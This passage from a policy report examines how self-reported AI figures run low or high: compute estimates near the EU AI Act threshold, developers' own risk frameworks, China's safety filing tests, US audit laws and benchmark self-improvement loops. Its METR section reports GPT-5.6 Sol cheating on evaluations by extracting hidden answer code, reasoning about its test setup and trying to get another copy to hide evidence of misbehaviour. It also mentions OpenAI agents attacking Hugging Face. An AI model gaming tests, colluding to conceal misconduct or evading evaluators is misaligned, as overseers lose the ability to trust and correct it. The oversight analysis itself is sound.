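A provider that knows it has passed 10²⁵ must notify, whatever it estimated earlier, so the margin does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10²⁵. But the Commission compares only the estimate with the threshold and ignores the upper end of its error range. It could instead require notification whenever that upper end exceeds 10²⁵. A provider with a 30% margin would then have to notify from 7.7 × 10²⁴, and one that could show its figure was accurate within 5% only from 9.5 × 10²⁴. This would give providers a reason to measure precisely, but some that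 are truly below the threshold would have to notify.

Honest errors matter more often when they are larger. Erben and colleagues compared the two formulas on 23 estimates from the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute behind AI models. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier research they cite found differences of at most about a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some inputs.

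If the two methods' errors are independent, average zero and have the same spread, a typical gap of a factor of 1.4 between their results implies a spread of about 0.13 on the log scale used in the worked example. The table shows how often a provider over the threshold would then get a figure below it.

| True training compute (FLOP) | One method | Lower of the two methods | Geometric mean of the two |
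|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 38% | 61% | 33% |
| 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 19% | 34% | 11% |
| 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 9% | 17% | 3% |
| 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 1% | 2% | under 0.1% |

Providers with full logs should do better than this. Even with errors of this size, the selection formula gives a typical shortfall of only about 3% across all exempt models, if providers' true figures vary as widely as the risks in the worked example and half of them are below the threshold. Selection bias is therefore a much smaller problem for a cut-off based on compute than for one based on risk. Nearly all of the wrong exemptions go to models within a factor of two of the threshold.

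The middle column of the table shows estimate shopping. Erben and colleagues recommended a rule that would prevent it, under which providers would report both estimates and the regulator would use their geometric mean (the square root of their product), but the Commission lets the provider choose. A provider whose two estimates were 9.3 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ could submit the first, and the geometric mean of 1.1 × 10²⁵ would still be within 30% of the submitted figure. If the Commission learned of the second estimate, the provider would find it harder to claim that it did not expect to cross the threshold.

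### What the provider has to count

A provider can also change its compute figure by choosing what to count. The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. It lists exceptions because some computation is hard to trace or helps the model only indirectly. The table applies the rule to the run at 38% utilisation, with invented amounts for the additional work.

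| Additional work | Does it count? | Total for the 9.7 × 10²⁴ run |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that takes 5% as much compute as the main run | Yes | 1.02 × 10²⁵ |
| Generating 2 trillion tokens of private synthetic data and training on a tenth of them | Yes, including the discarded tokens | 1.01 × 10²⁵ |
| Generating the same data and publishing it | No | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Merging in a second model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train | Yes | 1.07 × 10²⁵ |
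| Training a reward model, which scores the main model's answers, with 5 × 10²³ FLOP | No | 9.7 × 10²⁴ (1.02 × 10²⁵ if it counted) |
| Training a parent model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for the new model to imitate | No | 9.7 × 10²⁴ (6.0 × 10²⁵ if it counted) |

Synthetic data is text that an AI model generates for training. Each token requires only a forward pass, so generating 2 trillion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model takes 4 × 10²³ FLOP. If the provider counted only the tenth of those tokens that it used, its total would be 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the provider would stay exempt. The Commission excludes published synthetic data from the count because other developers may be unable to tell it from ordinary text. As the guidelines are worded, a provider could therefore get back below the threshold by publishing its dataset.

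The exception for parent models makes the largest difference. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on a larger one's output, which gives it much of the larger model's ability for a fraction of the compute. The smaller model's compute figure can be accurate and still be a poor measure of what the model can do. Correcting for measurement error would not fix this, because the problem is the use of compute as a stand-in for capability.

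Providers need not count compute spent on safety tests, failed experiments or research that produced only knowledge. They may also leave out compute used to recalculate activations (intermediate results) to save memory. Recalculating all activations amounts to a second forward pass, which adds a third to the compute. A provider that did this and used 1.28 × 10²⁵ operations in total would correctly report 9.6 × 10²⁴.

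Erben and colleagues would instead count only computation that directly updates the final model or depends on its current state. This excludes most synthetic data, although they acknowledge that the Act's preamble says to count it. They would also let providers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total. This allowance would be generous near the threshold, since a true total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ could be reported as about 9.6 × 10²⁴.

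They also warn that every such definition encourages developers to design training methods around it. For example, a growing share of compute goes into training after the main run, and for DeepSeek-R1 that share was about 20%. At that share, a provider whose main run used 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

### How the Commission could check a figure

The easiest check is to compare the results of the two formulas. But Erben and colleagues would treat a discrepancy as evidence of non-compliance only if it exceeded a factor of ten, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. The check could therefore expose a provider that hid most of a very large run, but it could not settle whether the run in the example was at 38% or 42% utilisation. It also relies on numbers that the provider supplies, so a provider that consistently falsifies the inputs to both formulas will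 pass.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, could make its own estimate. Erben and colleagues suggest calculating it from the energy the training run used. The Office could also estimate compute from public information, which works well for models far from the threshold. According to the German trade article *Neu*, the Austrian regulator RTR puts Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if the true figure were half that, the model would be over the threshold. With the same factor-of-two uncertainty, an outside estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ would mean a true figure between 4.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.9 × 10²⁵, which could be on either side of the threshold.

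Cloud companies hold better evidence, because they bill developers for chips and hours. In the example, the bill would confirm that the developer rented 10,000 H100s for 30 days. That gives an upper limit of 2.6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and data on the traffic between chips could narrow the estimate further. The main obstacles are legal, because it is unclear whether the Act gives the Commission access to these records, and about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. A developer can also split its work among several cloud companies, or own the data centre itself, in which case the usage records come from the developer.

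Erben and colleagues suggest finding undeclared training runs by requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers and by keeping a register of big clusters. They also propose looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Such a result would justify questions to the developer, but efficient training or distillation can lawfully produce the same pattern.

Unlike these methods, whistleblowers can supply evidence of what the provider believed. The AI Office has an anonymous channel for people who work with model providers, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes. An engineer could use it to report a second, higher estimate that the company discarded. The channel will not reveal a mistake that nobody in the company has noticed.

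The Commission could use its formal powers to follow up such a lead. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a provider crosses the threshold without notifying the Commission, the Commission can designate its model as one with systemic risk, and the extra duties apply from the moment of crossing. The two-week notification period also starts then, so even an honest underestimate appears to be a breach.

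The Commission can also designate a model that is truly below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, which has 60 independent members according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. This power is the Act's best protection against the selection effect because it does not depend on the provider's figure. However, someone must first notice the model, and the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision.

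### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, described that date as the end of the grace period. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, but sources differ on the exact date. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The TIC's en la Web blog post *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the requests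 at a press briefing on 1 September, which may be why some accounts date them to September.

According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. A provider that wrongly believed itself exempt would presumably not have received these extra questions unless the AI Office had classified its model independently.

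On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). It had not named the companies, some of which were Chinese, and a request does not in itself mean that a company has broken the law. Arab 48 says the replies from the 30 or more companies were about safety and security, whereas Mondaq links that number to the requests about training data. On either account, the first round did not focus on compute figures, so it provides little evidence of their accuracy.

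Fines may also be slow to come. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that he considers an order to stop using a system the greater threat to a company. For a provider close to the threshold, the deterrent would then be the risk of an interrupted release, which may be small if anyone is unlikely to recalculate its compute figure.

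### The threshold and the models just below it

The 10²⁵ threshold appears to be unchanged. The European Commission's page for the guidelines lists only the version of 18 July 2025 and mentions no revision. The EU amended the AI Act in June 2026, but Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describe later dates for other parts of the Act and mention no new compute threshold. The Commission can amend the threshold without a new law, and Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶ because the current one would include older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their projections of the number of models above 10²⁵, for dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to about 2,000.

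A higher threshold would change which providers benefit from an error. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a developer's largest run grows from 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months. The leading developers are now far above 10²⁵, and the models near it are from smaller companies or are large companies' smaller models. If the threshold were 10²⁶, more of the borderline models would be among the most capable, and wrongly exempting those matters more.

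If providers were adjusting their compute figures to avoid the extra duties, too many figures should fall just below 10²⁵ and too few just above. It is unclear whether this has happened. The notifications contain no figures from below the threshold, and outside estimates are too imprecise to reveal the pattern. An error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction would spread a cluster of models at 9.5 × 10²⁴ over a range from 6.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues consider one way a developer could hide compute, by combining a large model with several slightly smaller ones, and they know of no evidence that it would become common.

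Bunching would not prove misreporting either, because a developer may lawfully plan a smaller run to stay below the threshold. Erben and colleagues expect thresholds to push developers towards methods that use less compute. To distinguish misreporting from lawful avoidance, the AI Office could request the documentation of every model with a reported figure between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ and recalculate the totals from chip hours and measured utilisation. Totals for developers that had really trained smaller models would stay below the threshold. If the reports were too low because of selection or shopping, a noticeable share of the new totals would be above it.

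## Risk judgements made by AI developers

An auditor can use chip logs to recalculate training compute, but not to determine whether a model is safe enough to release. The developer makes that judgement under its own safety framework, a published document that lists the dangers it monitors and sets a threshold for each. Its staff test what the model can do, compare the results with the thresholds and decide which safeguards to add. They report their conclusion in a system card, a document released with the model.

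OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and has two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. A model can count as Critical for self-improvement if it speeds up research enough to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Ordinary capability tests don't measure this speedup directly, so OpenAI has to infer it from how well the model does on coding and research tasks, and it judges those results against a threshold it wrote itself.

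Developers can lower their estimate of a model's risk through their choice of tests, without misreporting any result. For example, a model that completes a dangerous task on 5% of attempts has about a 40% chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts, so a developer that reports the single-attempt rate gets a much lower figure. Testers can also give the model fewer tools or less time, or test a version whose safeguards make it refuse the task.

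The rule for combining tests can matter even more. Suppose a framework treats a model as dangerous only if it passes all five capability tests. If the results are independent, a model that passes each test 80% of the time would pass all five only about 33% of the time, so it would usually stay below the threshold. If passing any one test were enough, the same model would almost certainly cross the threshold.

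### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Scoring is another such choice, and a June 2026 evaluation shows how much it can change an estimate. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

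GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. The evaluators therefore had to decide how to score the attempts in which it cheated, and calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
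| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

There is a case for counting attempts where the model cheated as failures, for counting them as successes, and for leaving them out. Cheating does not show whether the model can do the task, and some of those attempts might have succeeded honestly, so counting every one as a failure tends to make the figure too low. Counting every one as a success tends to make it too high. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions but removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative.

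The choice of method changes the estimate by far more than the reported statistical error. The interval around 11.3 hours implies an error spread of about 0.23 on the log scale of the worked example. On that scale, leaving out the cheating attempts raises the estimate by 0.8 units, and counting them as successes raises it by at least 1.4. A confidence interval describes the uncertainty within one method, so a regulator that saw only the first row would not know about the other two.

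Suppose a framework's threshold were 40 hours, a normal working week. A developer could follow the usual method and report 11.3 hours, well below the threshold, without saying anything inaccurate. The figure would look unremarkable, since Transformer notes that it is about level with Claude Opus 4.6. The other two methods would put the same model above the threshold.

METR published all three figures and does not consider any of them a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. Any errors in those scores would therefore have affected both METR's conclusions and OpenAI's.

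### China's filing system

China has the closest thing to a working licence based on a provider's own tests. Its interim rules for generative AI require a security assessment. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes a 2024 technical document as the standard for that assessment. Under that document, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, providers assess their own services and submit the report when they file.

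The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since November 2025, built on this document and made it a national standard. It lists 31 kinds of risk, including incitement to subvert state power and disclosure of trade secrets. Most of its test methods are in an appendix for reference, but the 90% pass mark for safe answers is in the main text.

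| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to risky questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% safe |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
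| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |

The limit on refusals stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything. But the provider builds the question banks and writes the criteria for judging the answers, so it has more influence over the result than is apparent from the pass marks.

Sampling luck is a smaller problem. A model whose answers are safe 89% of the time has about a 17% chance of reaching 90% on a sample of 1,000. The standard requires one check by people and one by software, so the model's chance of passing both is about 3% if the samples are independent. If the provider could run each check three times and keep the best result, that chance would rise to 18%, or to 71% with ten runs. A model with a true rate of 85% would have almost no chance of passing, even with many runs.

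A provider can get a model through the test by choosing which questions to include. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each of 17 kinds of risk and at least 20 on each of the other 14, or 1,130 in total. In a bank of 2,000, the provider can choose the other 870 from any kind of risk. Suppose the model answers safely 85% of the time on the required questions and 99% on one easy kind. If all 870 come from the easy kind, the average across the bank is 91%, and the model will usually pass.

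Providers may also end up training their models on the test questions. The standard suggests that they collect questions that provoke risky answers, use them to improve the model and then test it again. This is a sensible way to improve safety, but if the same questions are in the assessment, the model will do better on them than on new ones. Several companies that have to pass these tests, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard.

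A fresh test using the authorities' own questions would deal with both problems. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that local officials of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, were testing companies' models with batches of questions as part of a mandatory review that also covered training data. An employee of one company said its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear.

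Officials can do this because the standard measures how often a model gives unacceptable answers, and anyone with access to the model can count them. They could not check an estimate of the probability of a serious accident as easily. It is also uncertain how strictly officials apply the standard. In its introduction to the English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says it is unclear how enforceable the more stringent measures are, given the competition in China's AI industry.

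### Who checks the developer's judgement

American and European rules for frontier models rely more on publication and outside checks than on filing. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework with their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. When such a developer releases a frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though it need not have used any.

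California added two laws on assessing and auditing AI systems in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert organisations to assess AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the scheme as voluntary. AB 1405 requires auditors to register from 2029 if they check AI systems for compliance with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

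New York's RAISE Act does not require an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to have one every year from 2028. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

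| Rule | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker sees | Penalty for a false statement or other breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer, if it wants one | Left open | What the developer shares | Developer: up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | The developer, from designated organisations, if it wants one | The developer may | Left open | Checker: loss of designation |
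| California AB 1405 | The developer, from registered auditors | The developer may | Left open, but the auditor must report gaps | Auditor: removal from the register and referral for enforcement |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer, if it wants one | Left open | What the developer shares | Developer: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, which must hire one | The developer | Unredacted material | Developer: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
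| EU code of practice | The developer, with exceptions | Left open | Enough access to run the tests | Developer: EU fines for misleading the Commission |

The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the Illinois penalties, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the terms on payment and access.

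On 29 September 2026, six technology companies also signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Each company can therefore choose its auditor, set the terms and decide what to show the auditor, and a false statement would be punishable only under a separate law.

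No regulator in the table assigns the auditor, and the developer usually pays. Researchers have tested this arrangement on factory pollution auditors in Gujarat. Illinois and SB 813 forbid fees that depend on the result. This removes the direct financial reward for a favourable result, but an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the developer.

SB 813 also allows a new kind of estimate shopping, because a developer could choose the designated organisation whose methods best suit its model. Each organisation proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies to the state for designation. Developers would have some reason to do this, since a court hearing a claim for harm may consider an audit, although the audit would not decide the case. The annual reports that designated organisations must file cover their methods and funding, but not the results of individual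 assessments.

AB 1405 requires the auditor to describe the limits of the audit, including material gaps in the evidence or access it had, and to keep its documentation for ten years. However, the report goes to the audited company, and the law does not require the auditor to send it to the state.

In the Illinois audit, the auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. The audit could catch a developer that skipped its own tests. But a developer that wrote easy tests into its framework could follow it exactly, pass the audit and still have a risk estimate that is much too low.

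SB 53 may even encourage easy tests, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, and stricter thresholds give it more ways to do so. The maximum fine of $1 million is also only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers, while the EU's maximum is 3%, or 15 times as much. The ban on misleading statements exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, but it would probably also protect a developer that reported 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and left out the other two figures.

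### Whether developers' judgements run low

Developers sometimes choose the higher risk level. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards before establishing that the model needed them. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause serious harm. Both companies described this as a precaution. OpenAI also told METR about incidents that reflected badly on GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

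Developers do not compete for a fixed number of licences. Few companies build frontier models, and no authority ranks their risk estimates and licenses the companies with the lowest, so the optimizer's curse, in its original form, does not apply.

A cut-off is enough to produce the selection effect without a ranking, even with a single applicant. Each developer also selects among its own model versions. If it tests a series of training checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and releases the first one that stays below the threshold, it has chosen that version partly because errors in the estimate made it look lower.

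Precaution reduces the bias, but by less than the safety margin applied. In the worked example with a cut-off of 10 in 10,000, the licensed models were typically 3.7 times as dangerous as reported. If every applicant multiplies its honest estimate by 3.2 to be safe, the share that gets a licence falls from 50% to 36%, but the licensed models are still typically 1.7 times as dangerous as reported. This is because the safety margin acts like a stricter cut-off, which adds to the selection effect. To remove the gap, applicants would have to multiply their estimates by about seven.

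A different kind of precaution works better against rough measurement. If a developer must assume the higher level whenever its tests cannot rule it out, vague tests no longer help the developer, because they rule out less. Anthropic and OpenAI did something close to this in these two cases. They also gave up fairly little by doing so, since both had safeguards ready and could still release their models.

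Having few developers makes the bias hard to detect but does not make it small. With the errors assumed in the worked example, a regulator would need to learn the true risk of about ten licensed models to distinguish an average shortfall of that size clearly from chance, and for rare accidents it will not learn the true risk of any of them.

### Comparisons with outside evaluators

An outside evaluator's judgement is the best available substitute for the true risk, and the published comparisons mostly support the developers. METR placed GPT-5.6 Sol below the Critical threshold and judged an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. It estimated the earlier model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. In 2025 METR also reviewed a report in which Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by its models to be very low.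 METR agreed with the conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument.

Three reviews by one organisation are a small sample, and the developers had some control over them. METR did both OpenAI evaluations under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR understood that OpenAI was checking only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns that its work "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

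A right to block publication can also create a selection effect. Suppose outside evaluators disagree with the developer in four out of ten reports, and developers block half of these unfavourable reports. Readers would then see eight reports, two of them unfavourable, and would estimate the rate of disagreement at 25% instead of 40%. There is no sign that OpenAI has blocked a report, but a reader who sees only the published ones could not tell whether it had.

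Evaluators may depend on the developer for resources as well as access. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR investigated. The investigation used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. It also relied on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack, and such a model might overlook the same things.

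Good behaviour in tests will also become harder to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since training could have taught the model to avoid detection. METR had already seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. METR says an evaluation before release cannot settle the question, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

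### Proposals for audits and regulatory tracks

An auditor that can see only part of a developer's work has to decide where to look. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) study this problem with a theoretical model in *Unpacking the Black Box*. A company builds a complex prediction algorithm, and a regulator audits it afterwards but receives only a simplified description. Some companies want to distort the predictions, as a lender might to make its loans look safer, and the regulator does not know which companies these are.

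In their analysis, the most useful audit examines the errors that the company would gain from, rather than explaining how the algorithm behaves on average. If the company wants to distort the algorithm in only one way, an audit that can obtain one piece of information about that distortion can remove the problem entirely. This suggests asking an AI developer about the choices that lower a risk judgement, such as discarded tests, the number of attempts and the scoring of cheating, before reading the general account in the system card.

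The result is limited here because the audit is only second best when a company can distort its algorithm in more ways than the audit can examine, and developers can distort a risk judgement in many ways. In the model, failing an audit also carries an infinite penalty, far larger than a $1 million fine. Blattner and colleagues apply their theory to consumer lending, where the regulator can eventually see who failed to repay.

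Another proposal would have developers reveal their risk by choosing between two kinds of regulation. The blogger aritang (2026) summarises it from a *Wall Street Journal* article by the economist Roland Fryer. Under the first, a developer gets lighter rules in return for full transparency to a certified auditor, with ruinous consequences if it is hiding something. Under the second, it can keep its secrets but must pay the full social cost of any harm. A developer that knows its models are dangerous should choose liability, and that choice would tell the regulator about the danger.

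Whether this works depends on the prices. Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion. A developer that puts its annual risk at 6 in 10,000 expects to pay $6 million a year under the liability track, and one that puts it at 15 in 10,000 expects to pay $15 million. The audit track separates them as intended only if the first developer expects an audit to cost less than $6 million and the second expects it to cost more than $15 million. The liability track also assumes that the developer could pay $10 billion after an accident. Blattner and colleagues argue that penalties based purely on outcomes are generally not the best policy, because honest companies become too cautious for fear of being blamed for bad luck.

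The summary by aritang mentions two open problems. Regulators cannot see everything a developer does after choosing a track, and some companies, such as start-ups still learning about their own systems, do not know how risky they are.

The second problem brings the selection effect back. In the round of five equally dangerous developers, the two that estimated their risk at 6 and 8 in 10,000 would honestly choose the audit track and the one that estimated 15 would choose liability, so the menu would sort them by their errors. An auditor with independent tests could discover this, but would then have to decide whether to apply the ruinous penalty to a developer that had hidden nothing. An auditor that repeated the developer's own tests would probably confirm the low estimates, and both developers would keep the lighter rules.

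## AI benchmark scores: self-report, correction and fresh test compared

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. The true score is the share the model would get right on an endless supply of similar questions. Unlike a risk of catastrophe, it can be estimated closely, using new questions that played no part in choosing the model. Benchmarks are therefore the part of AI evaluation where researchers have measured the selection effect.

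When a developer tries many versions of a system and picks the one with the highest score, the reported score tends to be too high if it comes from that same test. Selected risk estimates, by contrast, tend to be too low.

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by visitors' votes between pairs of answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the Arena let a small group of preferred providers test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes against its rival.

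Some of that gain could be real, since the best of ten different variants may well be better than the typical one. But the researchers also entered private variants and found that submitting several entries gave an advantage even when the models were identical. This is estimate shopping, even though every score came from genuine votes.

### Loops that select their own improvements

The most detailed measurements come from systems that improve themselves by trial and error. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for a task. In each of 20 rounds, the model was given some of its mistakes and wrote four new versions of the instructions. The program scored them all on the same small selection set of questions and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version. Hu and Tang then scored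 the results on 600 questions not used for selection.

The tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer they call for (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the main runs and repeated each of four model-task combinations eight times.

With 16 questions in the selection set, the final score exceeded accuracy on the 600 other questions by 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the combination. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On the banking task with 16 questions, the score on the selection set rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the other questions fell by 0.6 points, which could be chance.

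The gap is so large partly because most rewrites made the instructions worse. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of them improved on the current version. The program accepts a harmful rewrite only when measurement error makes it look like an improvement, just as a model that is too dangerous for a cut-off passes only when error makes it look safe enough. If a rewrite's true effect is one standard error below zero, its measurement error averages zero over all attempts but about 1.5 standard errors over accepted attempts.

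Reusing the questions increased the overstatement. With 16 questions, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in the second half of the run.

Published tools show the same effect. GEPA, a program that optimises prompts, started from an already good prompt and selected prompts using 16 questions. The reported gain was 25 points on both TREC and the banking task, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 questions, the reported gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9. GEPA's developers report accuracy on separate test sets, so these results do not discredit their published figures.

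### Three reports of the same gain

Hu and Tang compared three ways to report how much a loop had improved on its starting instructions. The loop's own figure is the gain on the questions it used for selection. The shrunken figure reduces each accepted gain according to how much of the difference between that round's candidates was probably noise. The fresh test scores only the starting and latest instructions, on questions the loop never used for selection.

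The first number in each table cell is the average error in percentage points, and the second is the typical size of the error (the root mean square). A report can have an average error of zero and still be far off in a single run.

| Report | Selection set of 16 | Selection set of 64 | Selection set of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop's own figure | +10.8 / 15.5 | +6.1 / 9.0 | +1.8 / 4.7 |
| Shrunken figure | +0.7 / 10.7 | −0.7 / 7.6 | −1.4 / 5.3 |
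| Fresh test, 16 questions | 0.0 / 10.7 | −0.3 / 11.9 | +0.1 / 12.3 |
| Fresh test, 32 questions | −0.1 / 7.7 | −0.2 / 8.7 | 0.0 / 9.0 |
| Fresh test, 64 questions | 0.0 / 5.7 | −0.1 / 6.3 | 0.0 / 6.7 |
| Fresh test, 128 questions | −0.1 / 4.4 | −0.1 / 4.9 | 0.0 / 5.1 |

With a selection set of 16, the loops' reported gains averaged 17 points, while their real gains averaged 6.2. A fresh test of 64 questions removed the bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still nearly as large as the average real gain, so the test is much more informative about the loops as a group than about any one of them. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

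A small fresh test has a modest advantage over a larger self-report in the number of questions it needs, and a very large advantage in the total number of answers. A fresh test of 32 questions is about as accurate as the loop's own figure from 64 (8.7 against 9.0), though none of the fresh tests matches the loop's own figure from 256. The loop with 64 questions scored four candidates in each of 20 rounds, which takes 5,120 answers, while the fresh test of 32 questions takes 64. Most of the loop's testing went into choosing between candidates and did not make the final figure more accurate.

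In the 256-question column, the loop's own figure, though biased, has a smaller typical error for a single system than an unbiased fresh test of 128 questions. But its remaining bias of 1.8 points does not average out across many systems, so a regulator responsible for all of them would have to allow for it.

Shrinkage requires no extra testing, and with 16 questions it removed nearly all of the average bias but improved accuracy little beyond that. The shrunken figure had a typical error of 10.7 points, the same as a fresh test of only 16 questions, while the loop's own figure would have had a typical error of 11.1 points without its bias. With 256 questions, shrinkage made the reports slightly less accurate.

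The small average bias also combines large errors that offset one another. With 16 questions, the average error of the shrunken figure ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points across combinations of model and task. Shrinkage removed too much on TREC, where the first rewrites brought large real gains. It removed too little on the other two tasks, because it compares the candidates with one another and cannot detect an error they all share. A regulator that corrected every developer's figure by the same formula could likewise be right on average while penalising one kind of model and favouring another.

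Correcting the figures did not lead to better choices over a whole run. Hu and Tang tried a rule that uses data from earlier runs to shrink each gain before deciding whether to accept it. In single decisions, each using 16 fresh questions, this rule beat the simple rule by 0.77 points per decision, mainly by accepting fewer rewrites. Over whole runs it finished 2.1 points behind, which could be chance. A conventional significance test was too strict for so few questions and missed 7 to 12 points of real improvement on TREC.

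These experiments used fairly small models and changed only their instructions. The error sizes would not carry over to a frontier developer choosing between training runs, though the mechanism would.

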